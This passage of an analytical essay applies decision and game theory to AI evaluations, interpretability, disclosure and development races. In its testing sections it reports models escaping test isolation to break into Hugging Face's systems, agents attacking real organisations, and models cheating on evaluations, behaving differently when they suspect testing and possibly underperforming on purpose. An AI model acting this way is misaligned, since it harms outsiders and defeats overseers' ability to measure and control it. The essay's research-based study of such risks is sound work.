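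Many decision theorists treat such refusals as proof that the theory is wrong, and Neth notes that Buchak also counts them as a serious drawback. Ahmed and Salow, drawing on Buchak, reply that this begs the question. Expected utility theory implies that the benefits of evidence always outweigh the risk of being misled, but a person who cares more about risk may disagree. Neth adds that, under expected utility theory, people who doubt their own updating should also refuse evidence, so the theory's defenders have little ground to object.

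This kind of caution could affect real decisions about AI, since the people making them may fear a disaster more than its probability warrants. But caution gives them a reason to refuse a test only if a passing result would lead them to take a risk they now reject.

### Infinite lotteries and near-perfect predictors

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, statisticians and philosophers whose work Neth discusses, found exceptions that arise when a person has unusual probabilities over infinitely many possibilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks 1 with probability one-half, 2 with probability one-quarter, and so on. If it lands tails, he picks any whole number, all of them equally likely, which is possible only if each has probability zero. The chooser can take a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails. Its expected value is −0.5, so she declines.

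If she sees the number first, she will reason that it had some chance of coming up on heads and none on tails. So whatever the number is, she will become certain of heads and take the bet. The three concluded that Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved set of probabilities was the only theory they knew under which a person would never pay to avoid free data. However, a real test has finitely many possible results, so this problem can't arise.

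Das mentions another exception, in which the chooser's act is itself evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is hardly ever wrong has put $1 million in a closed box if he expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her also to take an open box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist judges an act by what it would indicate about the world, so she takes only the closed box and expects to find the million. If she looked inside first, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. The predictor would have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so she should refuse to look.

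Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it brings about. They would take both boxes whether or not they looked, so looking does them no harm. But they can also have reason to refuse free information when an act affects the facts it depends on. These cases matter for theories of rational choice but have little bearing on an ordinary release decision. A predictor who responds to what he expects the chooser to do is also close to being another player.

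### Choosing a plan before seeing the result

In place of Good's principle, Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker one they call Conditionality. A rational person will make her action depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. She chooses a plan in advance, such as "deploy on a pass, hold back on a flag", and need never learn the answer herself. For example, a gambler could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of silver and another if it isn't. She can still choose "deploy regardless" or "hold back regardless", so adding the conditional plans can't leave her worse off by her present standards.

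The proof requires her to rank her options consistently, but not to maximise expected utility or to update in any particular way. Good's theorem follows whenever looking and then choosing leads to the same act as the best plan. The person with the clock and the person with Allais's preferences are exceptions because looking and then choosing leads them to depart from the best plan.

A binding plan would also help with the practical cases. A laboratory that doubts its managers can commit to a response to a flag before the test. The divided experts can agree to deploy regardless of the result and keep their expected gain of 2, and the cautious decision-maker with *L* = 150 can commit to holding back. In these last two cases, the test then does neither harm nor good.

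Plans work best when people know what they might find. An evaluation with a pass mark has a short list of results, and a laboratory can decide in advance what to do about each. Interpretability researchers often find things nobody thought to ask about. A laboratory could promise to ignore anything unforeseen, but it would then lose much of the benefit of the research. To act on such discoveries, it has to interpret them when they come up, under whatever pressures it faces at the time. A laboratory that fears misusing what it learns therefore has more reason to be cautious about open-ended research than about a test with a fixed set of results.

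## Do interpretability and evaluations supply the kind of information the theorem assumes?

The test in the deployment example is free, has known error rates and changes what some decision-makers do. Tests of real AI models often lack at least one of these features. In the summer of 2026, several such tests led to break-ins or attempted attacks on outsiders. Evaluators can rarely say how many dangerous models a test would miss, and explanations of a model's behaviour often don't improve people's decisions.

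### What testing costs

A median run of AISI's hardest network test cost $168 in computing alone. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute also spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Testing can also be dangerous. To find out how much harm a model could do, evaluators often switch off its safeguards, and some give it internet access because a real attacker would have it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models obtained limited private data and some of the company's credentials, but that the incident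 did not affect OpenAI's customer data. OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible, delayed training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and used more computing power for monitoring. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that month in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

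AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments.

Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, which it blamed on a misconfigured test environment run by another company. It stopped external cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. OpenAI has also disclosed that its models reached a real website during tests by an outside evaluator, Irregular, which then paused the tests.

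Risks like these can cancel out most of a test's value. In the deployment example, the test is worth 5.2 to the decision-maker with *L* = 100. If running it carries a 5% chance of an incident in which she loses 100, the expected loss is 5, so the test is barely worth running. The chance of an incident probably rises with the model's abilities, so the models that most need testing are also the most dangerous to test. Stricter isolation reduces the risk but can make the test less realistic and therefore less informative.

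The theorem also measures the downsides of gathering information by the chooser's own values. A laboratory that didn't care about Hugging Face's data would see no downside to a break-in there, apart from any damage to its own business. A test can therefore do serious harm to others even if the laboratory sees no downside to running it.

The incidents did produce some information, but it was not free. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation and found that the model often attacked people even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would cause real harm.

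Interpretability research carries less of this risk because much of it studies numbers inside a model. But it has a different drawback if its findings help developers build more powerful models.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools, different instructions or more time. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

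Newer models have the same problem. In mid-2026 AISI showed that a model's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power. AISI described even its December network test results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

This asymmetry affects what evaluations are good for. Suppose the decision-maker knows that a test never flags a safe model but catches only 30% of dangerous ones. A flagged model is then certainly dangerous, but a pass lowers the probability of danger only from 20% to 15%. With *L* = 10 she would have deployed without the test, and she gains 0.6 from it because she can stop the flagged models. With *L* = 100 she gains nothing, because 15% is still far too high for her to deploy. A test like this can give a developer who plans to deploy a reason to stop, but a pass won't justify deployment to a cautious one. Yet Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers' arguments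 for a model's safety often rest on such tests finding no danger.

They do think failed attempts can provide some evidence about misuse, provided the evaluators are better than any attacker at getting the model to perform. Evaluators might have this advantage if they can retrain the model and attackers can't, but they lose it if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it. The problem is harder with a model that pursues its own aims, because it may be able to use abilities that its evaluators never brought out, and it might underperform on purpose.

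Models increasingly suspect that evaluators are testing them, which may change how they behave and skew the results in either direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in a safety test than in comparable real use. Successes can also mislead because models sometimes cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

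### Trusting a test too much

The deployment example shows how much a person can lose by overrating a test. Suppose everyone believes the test catches 90% of dangerous models, but it actually catches 30%, and it still flags 10% of safe ones. The decision-maker with *L* = 100 deploys any model that passes, as before. She thinks such a model has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, but the true chance is 16%. She expects using the test this way to be worth 5.2, but on average she gets 0.72 × 10 − 0.14 × 100 = −6.8. Without the test she would have held back and got 0.

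| Cost of deploying a dangerous model (*L*) | Without the test | What she expects with the test | What she gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 5.2 | −6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decision-maker in the middle row has the most to gain from a good test and the most to lose from a bad one, because her decision depends on the result. She still does better trusting an imperfect test than going without one, as long as it catches more than 64% of dangerous models.

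The obvious reply is that she overrated the test, and that imperfect evidence still helps a user who knows its limits. If she had known that the test caught only 30%, she would have ignored a pass and lost nothing. Anyone with *L* between about 13 and 51 would do best to deploy only models that pass, and would gain up to 1.6 from the test.

She doesn't need to know the exact figure either. Suppose she thinks 90% and 30% are equally likely. For a single release, she should treat the test as catching 60%. Deploying on a pass then scores −0.8, so she holds back. Finding out which figure is right before she decides would be worth 2.6 to her, since half the time she would learn that she could rely on the test and gain 5.2. Research into how well tests work can therefore be valuable even when it makes no model safer. It also helps if evaluators admit what their tests can't show, as *Substantive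 Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends.

This reply works in theory, but it requires an honest estimate of how many dangerous models a test misses. To measure that directly, evaluators would need many models they already knew were dangerous, and they seldom have them.

### A model of detection rates

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of testing for dangerous capabilities. It places all dangers on a single scale, *y*, and gives the tests at each level a sensitivity, *r(y)*, the rate at which they detect danger of that severity. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. Because the model assumes no false alarms, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

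Suppose a government wants to act once AI passes a danger level *y\**, and the true level has since risen to *y*ₜ. The probability that evaluators have missed the crossing is

exp(−∫ *r(u)* d*u*),

where the integral runs from *y\** to *y*ₜ. The probability therefore depends on how much testing covers the range between the threshold and the true level. Tests below the threshold don't help, since a model that passes the threshold will also have passed every level beneath it.

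In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With weak but steady testing, at a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing is just under 10%. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had the resources to build harder tests, the chance rises to about 40% (the integral is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and exp(−0.9) is about 0.4). Making the tests below level 6 four times as sensitive brings the chance back down to about 10%. But if the threshold lies in the thinly tested region, the chance of missing the crossing is above 80% with either set of tests.

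Bova and colleagues chose these numbers only for illustration, and real dangers may not fit on one scale. Still, their model shows that once evaluators run out of tests, their estimate falls further and further behind the truth, even if they noticed when the original threshold was crossed. This is a practical problem, since AISI has come close to running out of tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May two models were solving nearly all the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites. The institute then built a much harder test, but that one was no longer hard enough after its first use.

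Competition makes the gap harder to close because it leaves evaluators less time to build new tests. Bova and colleagues add that people on a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm. The estimate is weaker still if the party that designs the tests also wants to deploy the model.

### Whether looking inside is more reliable

In 2025 Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explained why he was no longer convinced by an argument he had once accepted. The argument is that interpretability could get around the limits of behavioural tests, because a deceptive model can tell its evaluators whatever they want to hear, but faking the computations behind its words seems much harder.

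Nanda's main objection is that people who make the argument hold behavioural tests to a strict standard without asking whether interpretability can meet it. Interpretability tools make errors, and a model can store many concepts in overlapping form (superposition), which makes them hard to separate. These difficulties would remain even if models were never deceptive. More generally, he doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Without a breakthrough, he expects neither approach to achieve this for AI far more capable than people, though he allows that large numbers of automated researchers might find one.

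He still wants the research to continue. An unreliable tool can be useful alongside others if it makes different mistakes from theirs, and systems that fall short of superintelligence may be easier to check.

The deployment example supports him on this. The original test was worthless to the decision-maker with *L* = 1,000. Suppose she also has an interpretability tool that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On its own, this tool would also be worthless to her. But if the two make their errors independently, only 2% of dangerous models pass both. Deploying the models that pass both scores 0.648 × 10 − 0.004 × 1,000 = 2.48, so the two together are worth having. If the tool instead misses every dangerous model that the test misses, the pair is worth nothing to her. For someone this cautious, whether a new tool catches what the existing tests miss matters more than how good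 it is on its own.

### Whether the information improves decisions

Evaluations can change decisions. OpenAI attributes its stricter safeguards partly to the capabilities of its Astra model and partly to the Hugging Face incident. But a test may measure something other than what the decision depends on. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus with an advanced AI model than with only the internet. In a separate trial of 153 people attempting laboratory work, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether they completed a multi-stage task. Someone deciding how tightly to restrict those models would have drawn very different lessons from the two results.

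Explanations have a weaker record than evaluations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve them. To find out why, they propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. An analyst first describes the decision in expected-utility terms and then estimates three quantities:

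- how much better an ideal reasoner would do by using all the information in each case than by relying on the overall probabilities, which sets a ceiling on what any explanation could achieve
- how much of that improvement people do not already make unaided
- how much people's results actually change when experimenters give some of them the explanation at random.

Any explanation that a program computes from the case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, because she already has both. Guo and colleagues prove this using Blackwell's theorem. Good's theorem concerns ideal reasoners, so it can't establish that such an explanation is useful.

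They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from the information in the highlights. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations contained little that people had not already worked out. The researchers could have discovered this beforehand by testing people without the explanations.

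A third experiment was closer to an AI safety audit. Guo and colleagues trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A language model, standing in for a human judge, had to tell which kind of training a model had received, with the help of features found inside it. One or two features made no difference to the judge's accuracy, three raised it by 2 points and five by 4. An ideal reasoner would have gotten nearly all the useful information from the first three, so the judge left much of that information unused.

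These results are only indirect evidence about interpretability work at AI companies. Specialists who spend weeks investigating a model may get more from its features than a language model does when answering a prompt. But the experiments show that information can be present and relevant without helping the recipient much.

Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, as a decision-maker with *L* = 10 would. Someone with *L* = 100 might find the same explanation much more useful, or of no use at all. Guo and colleagues suggest that an analyst who doesn't know the right utilities should repeat the calculation for a wide range of them. If one explanation is more useful under all of them, people with different values can agree that it is more informative.

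## How can better information hurt someone who deals with others?

A free and accurate test can leave a person worse off if other people act differently because she has it. Good's proof assumes that she could ignore the result and be no worse off than if she had never looked. But in a game, the economist's term for any situation where people's choices affect one another's outcomes, others may respond to her being informed. If they do, ignoring what she learned won't restore her old position.

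### Secret knowledge and open knowledge

Better information can hurt someone who deals with others even when it comes from a truthful adviser who is on her side. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe a game in which the world is in one of two equally likely states. A defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and at the same time an attacker goes left or right. Each cell below gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

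| | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without advice, the defender would guess wrong half the time, so guessing would score −4 or −3 on average and she declines. The attacker foresees this and goes right, so she gets 3. Now suppose an AI that knows the state can tell her privately. Whichever way the attacker goes, a correct guess is worth 1 more to her than declining, so the AI will tell her and she will guess. The attacker knows she has this adviser, so he goes left, and she gets 2. He gets 1 with or without the advice, so it lowers her payoff by 1 without raising his.

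Her payoff depends both on what she knows and on what the attacker thinks she knows:

| | Attacker thinks she doesn't know | Attacker thinks she knows |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know the state | 3 | 1 |
| She knows the state | 4 | 2 |

If the attacker's belief stays the same, knowing the state always raises her payoff by 1, as Good's theorem would suggest, but his belief that she knows lowers it by 2. She would get 4 if she could learn the state in secret, and only 1 if he wrongly thought that someone had told her. Going left is better for him whenever he thinks it more likely than not that she knows, so he doesn't have to be certain.

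Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* describes a game with the same pattern. A player gets 2 if she is uninformed, 1 if she is informed and her opponent knows it, and 3 if she is informed and he doesn't know it. According to Liu, this is because the player's decision to become informed changes the probability of what her opponent will do, whereas Good's theorem assumes that the chooser's acts don't affect the state of the world. Liu also shows that a player who holds a range of probabilities, and chooses as cautiously as the committee with the two urns, can lose even from information that her opponent doesn't know she has.

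Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual examples don't show information doing harm. They compare two different games, and the other players know which one they are in, so their information has changed too. Neyman proves that if one player's information improves and everyone else's stays the same, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing only their own). This is a good defence of the theorem, but it is little help to a laboratory that announces its evaluations, invites outside testers and publishes reports, because rivals and criminals can't be expected to act as if the laboratory had learned nothing.

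If an informed player promises to ignore what she knows, others might not believe her. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) uses a standard example from economics to show why. Two manufacturers of the same product choose how much to make. Suppose that production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

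Suppose that the second manufacturer will see the first one's output before she chooses. He makes 6, because he knows that her best response will be to make only 3. The price falls to 3, so he earns 18 and she earns 9. She would like to announce beforehand that she will make 4 whatever she sees, since he would do best to make 4 too if he believed her. But he won't believe her, because he knows that once he has made 6, she would earn 8 by sticking to 4 and 9 by making 3.

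Zero-sum games, in which one side gains whatever the other loses, are an exception. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) note in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* that extra information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff in these games. A player's best uninformed strategy guarantees her a minimum payoff however her opponent responds, and she can still use it when she knows more. The defender in the guessing game had no such guarantee, since she got 3 only because the attacker had his own reasons for going right.

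Outside zero-sum games, better information can help both players, only the one who receives it, or only the other, or it can hurt both. *I Don't Want to Know !* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of each. Developers racing to build powerful AI are not in a zero-sum game, since a disaster could hurt all of them, so the exception for zero-sum games doesn't cover them.

### When saying nothing gives the answer away

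In the guessing game, the attacker reacts to what he thinks the defender knows. He may also learn about her from what she chooses not to publish. In a second game from Mattsson and colleagues, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack.

| Attacker's choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
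| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If nobody can find out which type the defender is, the attacker's average payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. So he chooses a minor attack, and she gets 2.

Now suppose an AI on the defender's side knows her type and can prove it publicly. When she is strong, the AI will prove it, because the attacker will then leave her alone and she will get 3. So if the AI stays silent, the attacker concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Breaking the silence would only confirm that she is weak, so the AI can't help her. Her expected payoff is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.5. Being able to prove her strength lowers her expected payoff by 5.5, even though the AI never lies and always does what is best for her at the time.

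A developer who can publish verified safety results may be in a similar position. Suppose its safeguards against misuse are either strong or weak, and an independent evaluator can certify which. Developers with strong safeguards will publish their certificates. Criminals will then assume that a developer without one has weak safeguards and will concentrate on its models. A developer that doesn't yet know its own result might therefore prefer that no such certificate existed. It might even refuse a free test, provided outsiders could see that it hadn't taken one. Using the game's payoffs, being visibly untested is worth 2 to the developer, and taking the test is worth −3.5.

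The example depends on the attacker being confident that a silent developer is weak. He prefers a major attack only if he thinks there is less than a 25% chance that a silent developer is strong. Suppose 40% of developers with strong safeguards can't publish proof for innocent reasons, such as the evaluator's fee or a trade secret. A silent developer then has a 29% chance of being strong, so the attacker sticks to minor attacks. Developers with certificates get 3 and the others still get 2, so certification raises the average to 2.3 and leaves no developer worse off. But if evaluation becomes cheap and routine, fewer developers will have an innocent reason for silence, and the original problem returns.

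The game also leaves out repairs. A developer that discovers a weakness may be able to fix it before anyone attacks, and then prove that it has. If the repair lowers the developer's payoff by 1, it gets 3 when its safeguards were strong from the start and 2 when they weren't. Its average is then 2.5, so it is better off with the test. This holds for any repair that lowers the payoff by less than 2. For AI developers, the danger is therefore greatest where a test exposes a weakness that they can't fix quickly. The loss in this example falls on the developer, and customers and regulators may be glad to know which developers have weak safeguards.

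### News that destroys insurance

Public information can also do harm when nobody is trying to outwit anyone. The economist Rasmusen (2009) imagines two workers, Smith and Jones, who know that their employer will randomly promote one of them and fire the other. The promoted worker will get 100 and the other 0. Both dislike risk, so they would agree that the winner will pay the loser 50. Rasmusen says that if an outsider offers to tell them who will lose before they make this agreement, they should refuse to listen.

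Suppose each person's utility is the square root of his wealth, so extra money matters less the more he has. With the agreement, each is sure of 50, which gives him a utility of about 7.1. Once they know who will win, the winner has no reason to share, so he keeps all 100 and gets a utility of 10, while the other gets 0. If they expect the outsider to tell them, each has an expected utility of 5, the same as he would get from a guaranteed 25. Each would therefore pay up to half of his 50 to keep the outsider quiet.

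Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a community of people who dislike risk would pay someone not to reveal the future before they had traded. They would learn who will be rich and who will be poor, but the group would be no richer. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, identifies conditions under which better information makes everyone in such a market worse off.

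If instead only Smith knew the outcome and Jones suspected nothing, Smith would agree to share when he was going to lose and refuse when he was going to win. His expected utility would rise to 8.5 and Jones's would fall to 3.5. But if Jones suspected that Smith knew, he would realize that Smith agrees to share only when about to lose, so Jones would refuse and both would be back at 5. Rasmusen lists as one advantage of ignorance that other people will trade with someone if they don't fear that he knows more than they do.

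Hirshleifer adds two qualifications. First, news does no such damage if it arrives after people have made their trades, so Smith and Jones need only sign their agreement before hearing it. Second, news can help people produce more, and this gain may outweigh the lost insurance. Suppose an early warning gives the loser time to find a job that leaves him with 30 instead of 0. Each man's expected utility with the warning is then about 7.7, so they should listen to the outsider, as they should whenever the warning leaves the loser with more than about 17. *The Two Faces of Information* describes the same trade-off for a whole economy, in which public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but limits the risks they can share.

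AI developers could face this problem if they wanted to pool the cost of accidents. They might all agree while nobody knew whose model would cause one, but a developer whose model had just passed a reliable test would see little reason to join. For AI evaluations, though, the effect of information on production probably matters more. The test in the deployment example prevents a loss, whereas the outsider's news only told Smith and Jones which of them would bear one. Developers who want to share the remaining risk can make the agreement before they run the tests.

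### Fixing the rule before the news arrives

Mattsson and colleagues point out that in both their games, the AI could prevent the harm by committing in advance to reveal nothing. The defender would then get 3 in the first game and 2 in the second, the same as without the AI. A non-binding promise of silence won't work, because the AI will want to speak once it has seen the state. Smith and Jones solve the equivalent problem with a contract that obliges the winner to pay even though he would by then rather not.

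A defender who can commit in advance to a publication rule may do better than with total silence. In the second game, suppose she commits to a lottery that lets her publish proof of strength 60% of the time when she is strong. The numbers are the same as when 40% of strong developers had an innocent reason not to publish, so she gets 2.3 on average instead of 2. But if she is strong and loses the lottery, she would gain by publishing anyway. If the attacker expects her to do that, he will again treat silence as proof of weakness. A rule to publish every result wouldn't help her, because it would expose her whenever she was weak.

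The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment central to the theory of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller can see this, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that a bargainer may gain from being unable to receive messages, as long as the other side knows it, because the other side then can't deter him by announcing its own commitment. Similarly, the second manufacturer would benefit if she could show that she could not see her rival's output.

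For Schelling, a commitment works only if the other side can see it and the person who made it can't easily escape. The seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet, for instance. He describes several ways to make escape harder:

- giving an agent instructions that nobody can change in time
- staking one's reputation on a public promise, which requires that outsiders can see whether one has kept it
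- relying on a law that the negotiator has no power to alter.

Commitments to remain ignorant are particularly hard to check. In the guessing game, a defender who had promised not to learn the state would get 4 instead of 3 if she looked secretly, so the attacker has reason to doubt her. But her promise still works if he thinks it more likely than not that she has kept it. A high price for the information can also help by making her less tempted to look. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which one player can buy information cheaply, so her opponent switches to a safer strategy and both end up worse off. She would prefer to commit to ignoring the information.

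Anyone who supplies information has to allow for recipients who can publicly commit not to look at it. In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, Taneva and Wiseman (2021) find that a supplier who overlooks this possibility may get very different results from those intended, even if the supplier only wants to help the recipients. If an institute offers developers free evaluations, some may likewise prefer to decline.

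AI companies have begun to accept disclosure rules that are harder to escape than a promise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the kind of access to a developer's systems, staff and documents that employees have, on terms agreed beforehand. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see it first and could remove sensitive information within narrow limits, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Because the evaluators would control the text, the developer couldn't suppress a finding just because it was unfavourable.

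This arrangement would prevent a developer from publishing only its good results, but it wouldn't let a weak developer keep its secret. The developer's main protection against attackers would be the right to withhold details of a flaw, along with any chance to fix it before the report came out. Even an omission could reveal something if the evaluators had to say that it was important.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly committed to hosting such evaluators. METR, formerly ARC Evals, has already carried out short assessments at both companies, the second with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The executives have staked their reputations on these pledges, which is one of Schelling's methods, but their reputations are at risk only if outsiders would notice them backing out.

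People who rely on a developer's account of its revised safety commitments might often miss that a commitment was weakened. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test their models and act on the results. It found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers failed to identify 64% of the significant changes by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient one that gives credit for mentioning the general kind of commitment affected. They failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. An AI system did the initial coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

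The law makes it somewhat harder for developers to retreat quietly. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days and justify the change, and the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to send each update to the EU's AI Office. Neither requires a list of what has changed, which Zhu thinks the law should add. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy of each revision to its main safety policy. But it has withdrawn the earlier texts of a separate compliance framework, so outsiders can't check its account of how that framework changed.

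## Does knowing rivals' capabilities make an AI race more dangerous?

Developers racing to build a powerful AI may skimp on safety in order to finish first. How much each one skimps depends partly on how capable it thinks it is compared with the others, which it can learn from evaluations. In the best-known model of such a race, the danger is lowest when no developer knows its own capabilities or anyone else's. Later models show that knowing more can also make a race safer, depending on how much luck decides the winner and whether developers can see each other slow down.

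### A race that the highest score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first truly powerful AI. (A journal published the paper in 2016.) The model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on ability and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.
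- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, they don't care who wins. If *e* is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

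Armstrong and colleagues worked out what the teams would do in equilibrium under three conditions. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

When the *n* teams have no information, they are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

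1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*.
2. It values its own success *e* more than a rival's, and the winner succeeds with probability *s*. The better chance of winning is therefore worth ε*se*/*μ*.
3. There is a 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.

The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

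If two teams have an enmity of 1, a capability range of 2 and no information, the formula gives *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk of disaster.

With private information, a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety because it would probably lose otherwise, while a strong team can be careful and still probably win. In this example, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so the stronger team always wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

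With public information, the gap between the teams determines the risk. The weaker team could win only by taking fewer precautions than the stronger one, and because it considers losing at least as bad as a disaster, it takes none. The stronger team then lowers its safety level just enough to stay ahead. If the gap is 0.4, it can keep a safety level of only 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If the gap is 1 or more, it can take full precautions and still win. A quarter of races have a gap that wide and carry no risk, and the rest carry an average risk of 56%.

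| What the teams know | Risk of disaster | Each team's chance of winning safely |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 29% |

Because these teams care only about winning safely, the last column is also each team's expected utility. Free information leaves both teams worse off because, as in the guessing game, each team's rival also acts differently. If one team could secretly learn its own capability while its rival kept taking full precautions, the first team's expected utility would rise from 0.5 to about 0.52. Each team therefore has an incentive to learn its capability, even though both are worse off if both do.

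An internal evaluation moves a team from no information to private information, and publishing the results makes that information public. In this example, most of the harm comes from the internal evaluations. Armstrong and colleagues call the effect an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information.

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", having no information is always at least as safe as having some, but public information is sometimes safer than private. With an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Public information can be safer because a team that can see it is well ahead has no need to skimp on safety, whereas two weak teams that can't see each other's capabilities may both do so.

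Other features of a race can matter more than what the teams know. Halving the enmity in the main example cuts the risk from 33% to 19% with private information and from 42% to 23% with public information. Adding three teams to the original two raises the risk to 60% even with no information, and to about 67% with either kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams or merging them, and doubt that anyone could do much to control what teams know.

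### When luck helps to decide the winner

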